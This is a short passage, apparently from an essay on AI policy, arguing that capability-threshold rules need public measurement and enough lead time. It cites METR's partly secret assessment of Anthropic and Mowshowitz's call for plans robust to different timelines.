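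Such a rule works only if enough of the measurement is public for people to trust it and the threshold leaves time to respond. METR's assessment of Anthropic met neither condition fully, because its most informative evidence is secret and the acceleration it found had been under way for about a year. Mowshowitz says a good plan must work if the decisive events come in 2027 and must not collapse if they come much later. A threshold that triggers restrictions could meet that standard if governments build the means to enforce the restrictions before anyone crosses it.
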